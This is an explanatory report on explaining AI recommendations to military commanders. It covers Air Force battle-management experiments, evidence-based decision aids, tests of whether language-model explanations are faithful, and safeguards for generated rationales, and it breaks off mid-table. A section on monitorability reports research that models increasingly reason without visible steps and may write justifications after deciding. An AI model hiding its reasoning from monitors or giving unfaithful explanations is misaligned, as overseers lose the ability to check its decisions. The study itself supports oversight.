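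Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the first event, in which a mixed US and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. With AI, they handled twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the run with AI came second.

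Six companies and one military team took part in DASH 2, an experiment in matching weapon systems to targets. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Reading a 15-second rationale for each solution would take 75 minutes per problem. In practice, the software's ranking determines which plans people look at, so explaining the ranking matters more than explaining any single plan.

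DASH 3 moved on to full courses of action, including supporting aircraft, fuel, timing and risk. US, Canadian and British staff took part. The results come from an official release, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. In May 2026, a larger event called MASH (the M stands for "Multi-") linked the three functions, so that one team's tool passed its output to another's. *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, also by Henley, describes Space Force members working as operators in the event for the first time. Another DASH followed in July 2026, with a crew led by a Space Force officer.

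| Event | What the software did | Speed | Quality of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Suggested possible actions | Seven times faster with AI | Errors on a par with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Matched weapon systems to targets | Under 10 seconds, with 30 times as many options as people alone | Accuracy on a par with people's |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Produced courses of action | Under one minute; people took about 19 minutes | 97% viable for the best tool; 48% for people |
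| MASH, May 2026 | All three functions in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one, according to one officer | No figures published |
| DASH, July 2026 | Supported decisions that involve trade-offs | No figures published | No figures published |

The software is much faster than people, but accounts differ on how much. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the events, said that in DASH 2 the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes. By those figures, the software finished in 1/120 of the time and produced plans at 400 times the rate. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that recommendations came 16 times faster. They may have measured different things, but neither explained how he arrived at his figures.

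### How good the plans were

The Air Force scored the DASH 3 plans itself. Its release does not give the criteria for "viable", the number of plans, or the scores for the tools that came second to seventh. It also does not state whether the scorers knew which plans came from software. The release compares the best of several tools with the typical performance of people, which favours the software.

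Ohlund described further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organizers deliberately chose problems outside the staff's normal training, such as protecting a disabled ship, and put the staff under stress. Everyone received about 20 pages of background beforehand, which people partly forgot but which remained fully available to the software. The company with the 97 per cent score had tidied all the data and reworked the written briefing so that its tool could use them. None of the tools was ready for operational use. The result therefore shows that software can do well on unfamiliar problems when the data are carefully prepared. A staff working on familiar problems with its own systems would probably score above 48 per cent.

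DASH 2 had shown that a plan can look sound and still fail. Claude said the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, is a plan that relied on an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) notes that such subtle errors are harder to catch than blatant ones and take more expertise to correct. Claude blamed the short development time and expected later versions to include the missing factors.

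These remarks are consistent with the official statement that the software was about as accurate as people. People's own plans were often faulty in DASH 3, so matching them is not a high standard. DASH 3 also did not show that developers had solved the weather problem. Henley reports that the simulation could not fully include weather, so the organizers announced effects such as airfield closures manually.

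The cloudy-weather plan also shows a limit of contrastive explanation. If the planner has no criterion for weather, even a faithful comparison of two plans cannot mention it. An officer would read accurate statements about range and timing and might trust the plan more because of them. A list of what the software considered would help, since an officer could notice that weather was missing. Model reconciliation would also help if the officer's model includes the clouds, because the planner's error would appear as a difference between the two models.

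According to DefenseScoop, the software in DASH 2 often explained its rankings, which gave staff more confidence in their decisions. But confidence is only useful when the plan is good, and no published account compares decisions made with and without explanations or checks whether the explanations helped anyone find a faulty plan. Researchers from the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on workload and teamwork during DASH 2, so a more detailed analysis may exist.

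The 2026 events make explanation harder because, in MASH, an early mistake can pass through two more tools before anyone sees the plan. If each of three tools were right 90 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, the chain would be right only 73 per cent of the time. As with the Brazilian design's agents, the module would need a record of which tool made each choice. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that analysis of the data was still under way. The operators evaluated the software's logic as experts, but the developers sat directly behind them and changed the tools in response, so the operators' praise is not independent evidence.

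The July event raised a different problem. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund says the staff now face ambiguous problems that require them to weigh trade-offs and have no perfect answer. Two competent officers can rank the same plans differently because they weigh those trade-offs differently. A single percentage of "viable" plans would then be of little use for judging whether the software recommended the right one.

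One Army brigade chose not to have AI recommend plans. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) reports on the unit, part of the 101st Airborne Division, which used language models in an exercise in April 2026. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said that the models "don't really understand three-dimensional space", so his staff developed the courses of action themselves. They used AI to help draft orders, and the first warning order went out in under half an hour. Bell also thought that AI could test plans that people had already made, which is close to setting out evidence without recommending a plan. This is one commander's judgement of general language models, and purpose-built planners may do better.

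### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence analysts had a method for setting out evidence without a recommendation long before explainable AI. Richards Heuer, of the US Central Intelligence Agency, developed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to stop analysts from settling on a favourite explanation and collecting support for it. The analyst lists all the reasonable hypotheses and the evidence, then marks whether each item of evidence fits each hypothesis. The analyst tries to eliminate hypotheses and tentatively keeps the one with the least evidence against it. The last steps are to check how far the conclusion depends on a few items and to note what future observations would change it.

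For the ship, the table could include two checks that the crew has not yet made.

| Evidence | Airliner, all reports right | Airliner, signals from another aircraft | Airliner, weather radar mislabelled | Military aircraft, false civil code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar track | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Civil transponder reply | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Signals labelled as military radar | Against | Fits | Fits | Fits |
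| Possible check: no other aircraft in that direction | Fits | Against | Fits | Fits |
| Possible check: a separate analysis confirms military radar | Against | Fits | Against | Fits |

The existing reports rule out only the first hypothesis. To tell the other three apart, the crew has to look for a second aircraft and get a separate analysis of the signals.

The table also shows a weakness of the method. The last hypothesis, deception, fits all the evidence, because a pilot who wants to pass for a civilian will produce civil-looking evidence. If the crew only counted the items against each hypothesis, they would tend to favour deception whenever they thought of it. The radar track looks useless in the table, although such a course is three times as common among civilian aircraft. The display should therefore show the strength of each item as well as whether it fits.

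The evidence that the method improves judgement is weak. In 2019, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel published an experiment in which they randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. The analysts trained in it did not follow all the steps. The results on confirmation bias were mixed, and the method may have made judgements less consistent. Software could carry out the steps in full, but someone would still have to think of the hypotheses.

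### Argumentation graphs

An argumentation graph shows how one piece of evidence can undermine another, which a table relating evidence to hypotheses does not. Each point is an argument, and an arrow from one to another means the first attacks the second. Phan Minh Dung set out the standard theory in 1995. In its most cautious version, software accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats the process with what is left.

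The ship's graph might start with three arguments:

- A: The aircraft is civilian because it sent a civil transponder code.
- B: The code is not good evidence because someone is faking replies in the area.
- C: The notice of faked replies does not cover the time of this reply.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so the software accepts C and rejects B. With B rejected, the software accepts A again. If an officer then finds that the notice does cover the time, that finding defeats C, so the software accepts B again and rejects A. The captain can follow each step and object to a particular arrow.

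The graph also distinguishes losing argument A from having evidence that the aircraft is military, and it shows when a conflict is unresolved. If the emissions report supports "military", the transponder supports "civilian", and the two arguments attack each other, the cautious rule accepts neither. Showing the captain this disagreement is more honest than forcing an answer, but it does not help the captain choose a response. Some versions break such ties by adding numerical strengths, which someone must then justify. Large graphs are hard to read, so a captain with four minutes could probably use only a handful of arguments.

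### Miller's case for hypothesis-driven support

Miller argues that explainable AI is wrong to concentrate on explaining recommendations. When software recommends a diagnosis and explains it, the doctor has to judge the software's reasoning as well as the patient's illness. People often don't do this, so the explanation does little to prevent automation bias or algorithm aversion. Miller proposes "evaluative AI", in which the person chooses a hypothesis and the software provides the evidence for and against it. The software may narrow the list, for example by highlighting three likely skin diseases out of seven, without having to pick one.

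The proposal draws on research showing that experts tend to form a few likely ideas by intuition and then test them one by one. In a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites, those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. Those who reached an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. A recommendation with a contrastive explanation helps little with this, because it lists the strengths of the software's choice and the weaknesses of the others. It also does not compare the rejected options with each other.

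Le, Miller and two co-authors turned the idea into a method. In Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, the software gives each item of evidence a weight, which is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative one opposes it, and zero does neither. With the ratios from the ship example and logarithms to base 10, the weights for "military" are:

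| Report | Before the notice | If the notice makes the transponder worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions report | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| Transponder reply | −1.0 | 0 |
| Radar track | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The method also lets a person multiply any weight by a measure of its importance. Le and colleagues give the example of a doctor who sets the importance of dense hair to zero when judging a skin image, because the model may treat the hair as evidence even though it is irrelevant to the diagnosis. An officer's instruction to discount the transponder reply would work the same way.

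Miller concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing several hypotheses probably takes more mental effort than considering one recommendation. He therefore recommends the approach for important, infrequent decisions for which people have time to explore their options. The ship captain's decision is important and infrequent, but the captain has only minutes to make it.

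### Experiments that compared the two ways

Le and colleagues ran the first controlled comparison. Members of the public judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it, a second saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for all three prices without a prediction. The third group was the most accurate. Its members were less likely than the first group to follow the model when it was wrong, and slightly more likely to reject it when it was right.

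A later experiment did not repeat this success. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, and paid a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. The Brier score in the table is the average squared error of those estimates. Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25.

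| What people saw | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (Miller's approach) | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, so the poor score in the last row may be due to chance. Only 63 per cent of that group opened the evidence in every round, which supports Miller's worry that people may ignore it. Kornowicz also notes that the model was not much better than the participants, so they could learn little from it.

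Both experiments tested members of the public, who had no deadline. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 35 doctors and other clinicians on a task closer to the captain's. The clinicians listened to reports of about 90 seconds each on 12 injured children, and had 30 more seconds to decide on treatment, including whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases, a display summarized the findings as they came in. In others, it also gave risk estimates and recommendations at the end, a quarter of which were deliberately wrong.

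With the summary and recommendations, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times those without AI. With the summary alone, they were 1.26 times as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the two displays did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not show that recommendations are better than information. The summary was simpler than what Miller proposes, since it did not sort the findings into evidence for and against each decision. Eighteen clinicians took the recommendations into account, and some said that a disagreement made them stop and think. Twelve ignored the recommendations.

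Benk and Miller (2026) argue in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* that accuracy may be the wrong thing to compare. Two people can be about equally accurate but make different mistakes. Suppose two officers each judge 100 military aircraft and 100 airliners. The first labels 84 of the military aircraft and 16 of the airliners as military. The second labels 93 of the military aircraft and 31 of the airliners as military. The first officer is right 168 times out of 200 and the second 162 times, but the second mistakes almost twice as many airliners for military aircraft.

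Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two things apart from the amount of evidence a person demands:

$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[Z(H) + Z(F)\bigr]$$

*H* is the share of military aircraft the officer labels as military, and *F* is the share of airliners the officer wrongly labels as military. *Z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so 84 per cent becomes 1 and 16 per cent becomes −1. Both officers have a *d′* of 2, so they are equally good at telling the aircraft apart. The first has a threshold *c* of 0 and the second has −0.5, so the second needs less evidence to say "military".

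Benk and Miller had 290 people in Britain judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but every group that saw a recommendation needed less evidence than people without AI to say that the theme was present. Their threshold was lower by 0.19 with a recommendation alone, 0.34 with a recommendation and explanation, and 0.21 when people could also explore other interpretations. For people who explored the evidence without a recommendation, the threshold was 0.09 lower, which was not statistically significant. People who knew more about the task were better at it, but their knowledge had no effect on the threshold.

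Whether a lower threshold is better or worse depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The participants started out very reluctant to say that a theme was present, with a threshold of about 1.16, so the recommendations moved them towards the neutral point of zero. On the ship, however, a recommendation that made the captain readier to accept "military" would put airliners at risk even if the total number of errors stayed the same. The threshold also fell most when the recommendation came with an explanation, which is worrying because navies would add explanations partly to make people more careful.

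### Does the second way take too long?

The usual objection to setting out evidence is that a commander has no time to weigh it. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people took 48.5 seconds per puzzle with evidence alone and 28.9 with a recommendation alone. Kornowicz's participants took about 11 seconds longer with evidence on request than with a recommendation. But Kornowicz reports that setting out evidence did not slow people down in Le's experiment, and Mastrianni and colleagues found no significant difference in the time the clinicians took.

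In Kornowicz's study, people who saw both the recommendation and the evidence took 57 seconds, and those who saw only the evidence took 56. This suggests that the extra time went on reading the evidence, and that leaving out the recommendation added almost none. If a navy wants its captains to read reasons, they will need most of that extra time with or without a recommendation. With a short rationale, the ship's captain has 200 seconds left to question, check and decide. An extra 20 seconds would fit within that, though a real identification may take longer to weigh than a word puzzle.

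The ship could use both approaches at different points. While the captain is working out what the aircraft is, the display could show the evidence for and against each hypothesis and the checks that would distinguish between them. It could then rank the radio warning and the escort, showing the weights and the main assumption behind the ranking. The captain could then form a view of the aircraft before seeing any recommendation, but the recommendation may arrive too late. In about a third of the decisions for which Mastrianni and colleagues had prepared a recommendation, the clinicians had answered and moved on before it appeared.

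## Explanations written by language models

The ship's display needs reasons written in words, whether it ranks responses or only sets out the evidence, but the calculations described so far produce odds, scores and times. A language model can turn these into a readable paragraph in seconds, but it can also write an equally convincing paragraph that misdescribes how the system reached its answer.

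### From a record to a paragraph

Explingo, a tool from 2024, uses two language models. The narrator turns a list of SHAP values into a short written account, and the grader scores the account for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the accounts did particularly well on accuracy and completeness but were sometimes wordy. The paper also describes XAIStories, a similar tool. In 93 per cent of cases, general users found its stories about SHAP values more convincing than the values alone. The stories also greatly improved people's understanding of the model's reasoning, but did not affect whether they agreed with the model's decisions.

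The narrator would receive the assessed 10 per cent probability that the ship is military and the likelihood ratio of each report. It would then choose the words and their order, and each choice can introduce an error. For example, "because" makes a claim about cause and "strong" makes one about size.

A language model can also give the wrong reason when it explains a choice between plans. It might write that the software ranks the radio warning above the escort because the warning is faster. The warning is faster, but it ranks higher only because it is less likely to alarm the aircraft's crew.

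### Three kinds of text that look alike

A captain might read "Probably civilian, because it sent a civil transponder reply" in any of three kinds of text.

| Kind of text | How it arises | What people can check | What they cannot check this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of logged reasons | A language model rewords what another program recorded | Each statement, against the log | Whether the log itself is right |
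| Visible reasoning | A language model writes out steps before it answers | Whether the steps are readable and complete, and whether altering them changes the answer | What the model worked out without writing it down |
| Justification after the answer | A language model that has already answered gives reasons | The facts, against the reports; the reasons, only by changing the input and asking again | How the model reached the answer |

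When a language model summarizes the fusion software's assessment, anyone can compare its explanation with the software's record, which shows that the transponder reply divided the odds by nine. If the language model made the assessment itself, no such record exists. The transponder reply may have determined the result, or an irrelevant word in the model's instructions may have done so, with the model then citing the transponder because it was a plausible reason.

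Visible reasoning, also called chain of thought, looks more trustworthy than an explanation written afterwards because it comes before the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring its legibility, which is whether a person can follow it, and its coverage, which is whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The paper distinguishes both from faithfulness, because a model can write a clear and complete argument that it did not use to reach its answer.

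*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a faithful explanation requires separating the decision from the writing of the explanation. The first kind of text meets this requirement because one program decides and another describes the decision, which is a good reason to prefer it for the ship.

### Change one thing and ask again

A faithful explanation reflects what produced the output, while a plausible one sounds convincing whether or not it is faithful. Researchers cannot read a language model's reasons directly from its internal numbers, so to test faithfulness they usually change one thing in the input and check how the answer and the explanation change.

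*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how to test whether an explanation is faithful. A model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and has to choose whether Jordan's motive was "to be helpful" or "to take credit". It chooses the first. The researchers then insert one word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, and the model switches to the second. Since nothing else changed, that word caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. If the model still writes about Jordan's generosity, its explanation is unfaithful.

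A change may or may not alter the answer, and the explanation may or may not mention it. Suppose a navy runs 100 such tests on a model that judges aircraft:

| | Explanation mentions the change | Explanation leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Change altered the answer | 40 | 10 |
| Change made no difference | 10 | 40 |

The ten cases at the top right are the most dangerous, because the captain does not learn what decided the matter. The ten at the bottom left waste the captain's attention on something irrelevant. With *a* and *b* for the top row and *c* and *d* for the bottom row, the score is the correlation between influence and mention:

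$$r = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}} = \frac{1600 - 100}{2500} = 0.6$$

Some older tests used only the top row, so a model could get full marks by mentioning everything. The correlation measure gives a score of zero to a model that always mentions the change and to one that never does.

Cheah and colleagues tested two small open models, the eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Before further training, both scored close to zero. Ordinary training on examples taught them to predict which changes would alter their answers, but they still left those changes out of their explanations. When the researchers instead rewarded the models for mentioning a change only if it altered the answer, scores rose to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on question sets outside the training data.

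The improvement carried over poorly to other kinds of change. After training on random neutral words, one model improved a little on phrases that revealed the user's own opinion, and the other did not improve at all. This is a concern for military use because an enemy's deception is unlikely to resemble the training examples.

Another test asks the model for a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have changed its answer. A tester can then make that change and check whether the answer changes as the model said it would. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found these explanations unreliable. It recommends running the altered input in a fresh session, because seeing its earlier answer may bias the model. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also measures how small the proposed change is and whether it involves the evidence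 people consider relevant. Without the size measurement, a model could pass by proposing a drastic change, such as saying it would have classified the aircraft as military if the aircraft had opened fire.

*From Plausible to Actionable* criticises these tests because removing a comma can unexpectedly change a language model's answer, so a switch does not always mean that the altered fact mattered. Testers could allow for this by also making meaningless changes and counting how often the answer switches, but the paper finds that they rarely measure this sensitivity separately.

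An explanation may be useful even when its faithfulness is in doubt. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people predicted how a model would answer an altered question. Reading the model's explanation of its original answer improved their predictions and made them less likely to assume that it would repeat that answer. They also became more confident, and the benefit depended on how the researchers had altered the question. This result is encouraging for an analyst who needs to learn how a system tends to behave. The captain, however, has to judge the aircraft, and predicting the software's behavior is only part of that task.

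### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Safety researchers read models' visible reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Monitorability is the extent to which they can do so. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading the reasoning works better than watching a model's actions alone, and that longer reasoning usually reveals more. It also found that frontier models were generally, but not perfectly, monitorable.

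More recent results are less reassuring. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) researches advanced models and tests them before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. One of these properties is a model's need to write out its working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about six minutes.

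Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes when it does reason in text. Models that predict text better before any further training can do more without written reasoning, and some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase its control over what it writes, as can training on text from other models. Wang and colleagues call the two properties imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In an outside analysis, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) also finds that better text prediction goes with more ability to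 work without written steps.

Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer. It made reasoning easier to monitor in all three test models whose reasoning had become less monitorable. In models without this problem, it made the reasoning more relevant to their answers.

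AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) is about the oversight of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, but its finding also matters for explanations. Weighing four short reports is probably easier than a 40-minute competition problem, so a current model could settle on "civilian" before it writes anything. The steps it then shows might be accurate, or they might be a justification written after the decision but placed before the answer. The captain has no way to tell which, so a navy should not use visible reasoning in place of a log.

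### An experiment with persuasive explanations

Marusich, of the US Army's research laboratory, and her colleagues tested how fluent explanations affect decisions. They recruited 320 people online. Half judged whether a person's income was above a threshold, and the other half whether a student would pass a class. For each of 20 decisions, participants saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, a language model that was right about 67 to 76 per cent of the time.

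One group saw only the prediction. The other three also saw an explanation, which the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The text appeared word by word, as in a chatbot. Participants then answered, rated their confidence and learned whether they had been right.

| What people saw | How often they followed the AI, compared with prediction alone | Share who were more accurate than the AI |
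|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | – | 30.0% |
| Neutral explanation | More often | 31.2% |
| Persuasive explanation | More often, but short of statistical significance | 22.5% |
| Extremely persuasive explanation | The increase tapered off | 23.8% |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although the researchers had expected it to fall as the explanations became more persuasive. The match between people's confidence and their accuracy did not differ significantly either. The differences in the last column of the table may also be due to chance.

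People followed a mostly correct AI more often, but their accuracy did not change because much of the increase came when the AI was wrong. All groups followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, but the difference was clearest among people who saw no explanation. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

People who read the extremely persuasive text took much longer to answer, and their times varied widely. Timing started only once the whole explanation had appeared, so the measured times leave out the wait for the text, which would also count against a real deadline.

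The participants were not officers, had no deadline and risked nothing. The most persuasive texts also contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which a navy would presumably forbid. The neutral explanations produced the clearest rise in reliance, so banning such language would not solve the problem, and the content of neutral explanations needs checking too.

### Checking the text before the captain sees it

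Suppose the ship's language model produces this rationale just before the cyber notice arrives:

> Very likely an airliner (90 per cent). The aircraft is holding a steady course at airliner speed, and its profile fits civil traffic.

Each part of the text is defensible, since the figure matches the log and the radar track supports the description of the course. But the assessment depends on the transponder reply, without which the probability of an airliner falls to 50 per cent. The text refers to the reply only through the phrase "its profile fits civil traffic", which doesn't identify it. The text also omits the emissions report, which is evidence against an airliner. A captain who then reads the notice about faked replies would have no reason to connect it with this assessment.

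Several safeguards, applied in order, would catch these faults:

1. **Generate only from the log.** The module gives the language model a fixed copy of the records behind this assessment and nothing else. The model can still add things it learned in training, such as what is normal on this route, so an instruction to use only the log is not sufficient by itself.
2. **Link each claim to a source.** The model attaches a record number to every claim, and ordinary code rejects any claim without a valid one. To keep "its profile fits civil traffic", the model would have to cite the transponder reply. A valid number does not prove that the record supports the claim, so a second program compares the two. The claim-by-claim check in *ConflictScore* could do this.
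3. **Check the numbers.** Code compares every figure with the log, along with its unit and what it refers to. "10 per cent civilian" contains a correct number with the wrong label. It is safer for the model to leave a blank and for the code to fill it in.
4. **Check for omissions.** Code requires the text to mention every report that changes the odds by a factor of, say, five or more. The transponder reply changes them by nine and the emissions report by twelve, so both must appear. The radar track changes them by three and is optional. A threshold in percentage points could miss the emissions report, which adds only about nine.
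5. **Fall back to a template.** If a check fails, the captain sees the same fixed template as when an explanation misses its deadline.

The corrected text might read:

> This is probably an airliner (90 per cent), but that estimate depends on one civil transponder reply. Without it, the probability is 50 per cent, because the emissions report points to a military aircraft.

The cyber notice is now clearly relevant to the assessment. When the software accounts for it, the first figure becomes a range of 50 to 90 per cent. Marusich and colleagues cite their earlier finding that information about uncertainty improved decisions compared with a prediction alone, which is another reason to include the second figure.

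Code should do as much of the checking as possible. A second language model, like Explingo's grader, can judge whether a sentence is clear, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Engineers can also use the change-one-thing test before the ship sails. If they set the transponder's ratio to 1 in a practice log and only the percentage in the text changes, the explanation does not reflect the evidence.

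All these checks compare the text with the log, so a rationale that repeats a mislabelled radar signal from the log will pass them.

### The agents offered to US commanders

US commanders are now getting tools that use language models for more than writing up another program's results. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a project with its Pacific, Southern and European commands. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the project's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into "clearly presented options" within seconds. Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself, and commanders make every decision. The contractors include Palantir, which also runs Maven, and Lumbra, which makes software for coordinating agents.

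The announcement promises testing and oversight but does not describe what a commander sees beside an option. The commander might see a list of source reports, the agents' visible reasoning, a paragraph written afterwards, or nothing. The announcement also does not state whether the system keeps the options it rejected.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* also reports concerns from two people outside the programme. Illia Pashkov, founder of the company SINT Labs, has seen agents compress weeks of analysts' work into an afternoon, but he sees danger in a confident agent "without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call". A defence intelligence security official said that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. If there is no reliable log, a language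 model can only produce a justification, because it has no record to summarize.

In April 2026, the start-up EdgeRunner AI released WarClaw, an agent that former military operators and other experts trained on military tasks. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) presents it as part of a move from the largest general models towards smaller ones that give users more control. Smaller models do not necessarily explain themselves better, since the two that scored near zero in Cheah and colleagues' test were also small.

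Thunderforge, a project of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, brings planning agents to the Pacific and European commands. In *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, its maker, Scale AI, advertises a 36 per cent cut in planning time. Like most of the Air Force's DASH results, that figure measures speed, and it comes from the company selling the product.

The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, an Army research testbed in which leaders can direct planning agents by drawing on a shared map, so that the agents are less likely to misunderstand what they want. Saving the drawing with the plan could also help with explanation, because an officer could then compare the agents' stated reasons with the instructions they received.

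## What a short rationale for a commander should contain

The contents of a rationale should depend on the decision it supports. A captain who reads an assessment can accept it, reject it, check something first or wait, and needs different information for each.

| What the captain might do | What the rationale has to provide |
|---|---|
| Accept or reject the assessment | What the system assesses or proposes, and how likely it is to be right |
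| Decide whether to believe that figure | The evidence it depends on most, and the strongest evidence against it |
| Check something first | The finding that would change the answer |
| Wait for more reports | The time of the latest data, and the time when the choice expires |

The model's name, its general accuracy and the weaker evidence can stay in the record for people who have time to read them.

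US intelligence analysts already work to a similar list. *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets for all US intelligence agencies, tells analysts to put the main message first and acknowledge significant contrary information. Analysts should also, where appropriate, name the signs that would change a judgement, and they should explain any change from an earlier one. The standards require analysis to arrive in time for action, but not to state when the decision expires. The ship's captain needs that information, though someone reading a daily briefing usually doesn't.

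### Three levels of transparency

In human-factors research, transparency is how much an automated aid shows its user about its own state, reasoning and predictions. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, divides transparency into three levels, modelled on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

| Level | What the aid shows | On the ship |
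|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, its aims and what it proposes | "Very likely an airliner" |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | The transponder reply supports this, and the emissions report is against it |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, the chance of success and the uncertainty | Where the aircraft will be in two minutes, and how sure the forecast is |

Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, a user may need only the proposed action (level 1) and its projected outcome (level 3). That might be enough for choosing between a radio warning and an escort, but it works badly for identifying the aircraft, because the cyber notice affects the reasoning at level 2. A captain who saw only the assessment and a forecast of the aircraft's position would not know that the notice mattered.

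The model also places uncertainty at level 3, with the predictions. The National Academies use a broader scheme, in which people can be unsure about the data, what the data mean, what will happen next, and whether a course of action will work. The captain mainly doubts the data, since the transponder reply may be fake, so the rationale should put that doubt next to the report it concerns rather than in a general warning at the end.

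Chen and colleagues expect users to trust an unreliable system less once they can see how it works. They also describe how a user may correctly reject bad advice and then choose another wrong answer, an outcome that simple counts of right and wrong reliance leave out. This can happen when a captain rejects a recommended response and has several others to choose from, but not when there are only two possible answers.

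Chen and colleagues set out a theory and some display designs, and experiments followed. In the best-known early experiment, published in 2016, Mercado and colleagues had people manage several uncrewed vehicles with advice from software. According to results quoted by the National Academies, adding the software's reasoning to the basic display increased correct acceptance of its advice by 11 per cent and correct rejection by 12 per cent. Adding uncertainty as well increased correct acceptance by only 2 per cent more, but correct rejection by another 14 per cent, so it helped mainly when the advice was wrong.

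### Adding reasons and confidence separately

A later experiment on a similar task, reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), had a less encouraging result. Each of 131 Australian undergraduates completed 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per mission to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect each one. Software recommended one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time.

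In half the missions, participants saw a basic display of the weight the software gave each criterion. In the other half, they also saw which vehicle it rated higher on each criterion, how it had calculated the scores, and how it predicted conditions such as rain would change them. About half the participants also saw a confidence label on each recommendation. They had learned that "highly confident" meant the advice would be right 90 per cent of the time and "somewhat confident" meant 60 per cent, and these figures were accurate.

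| What people saw | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Seconds per correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
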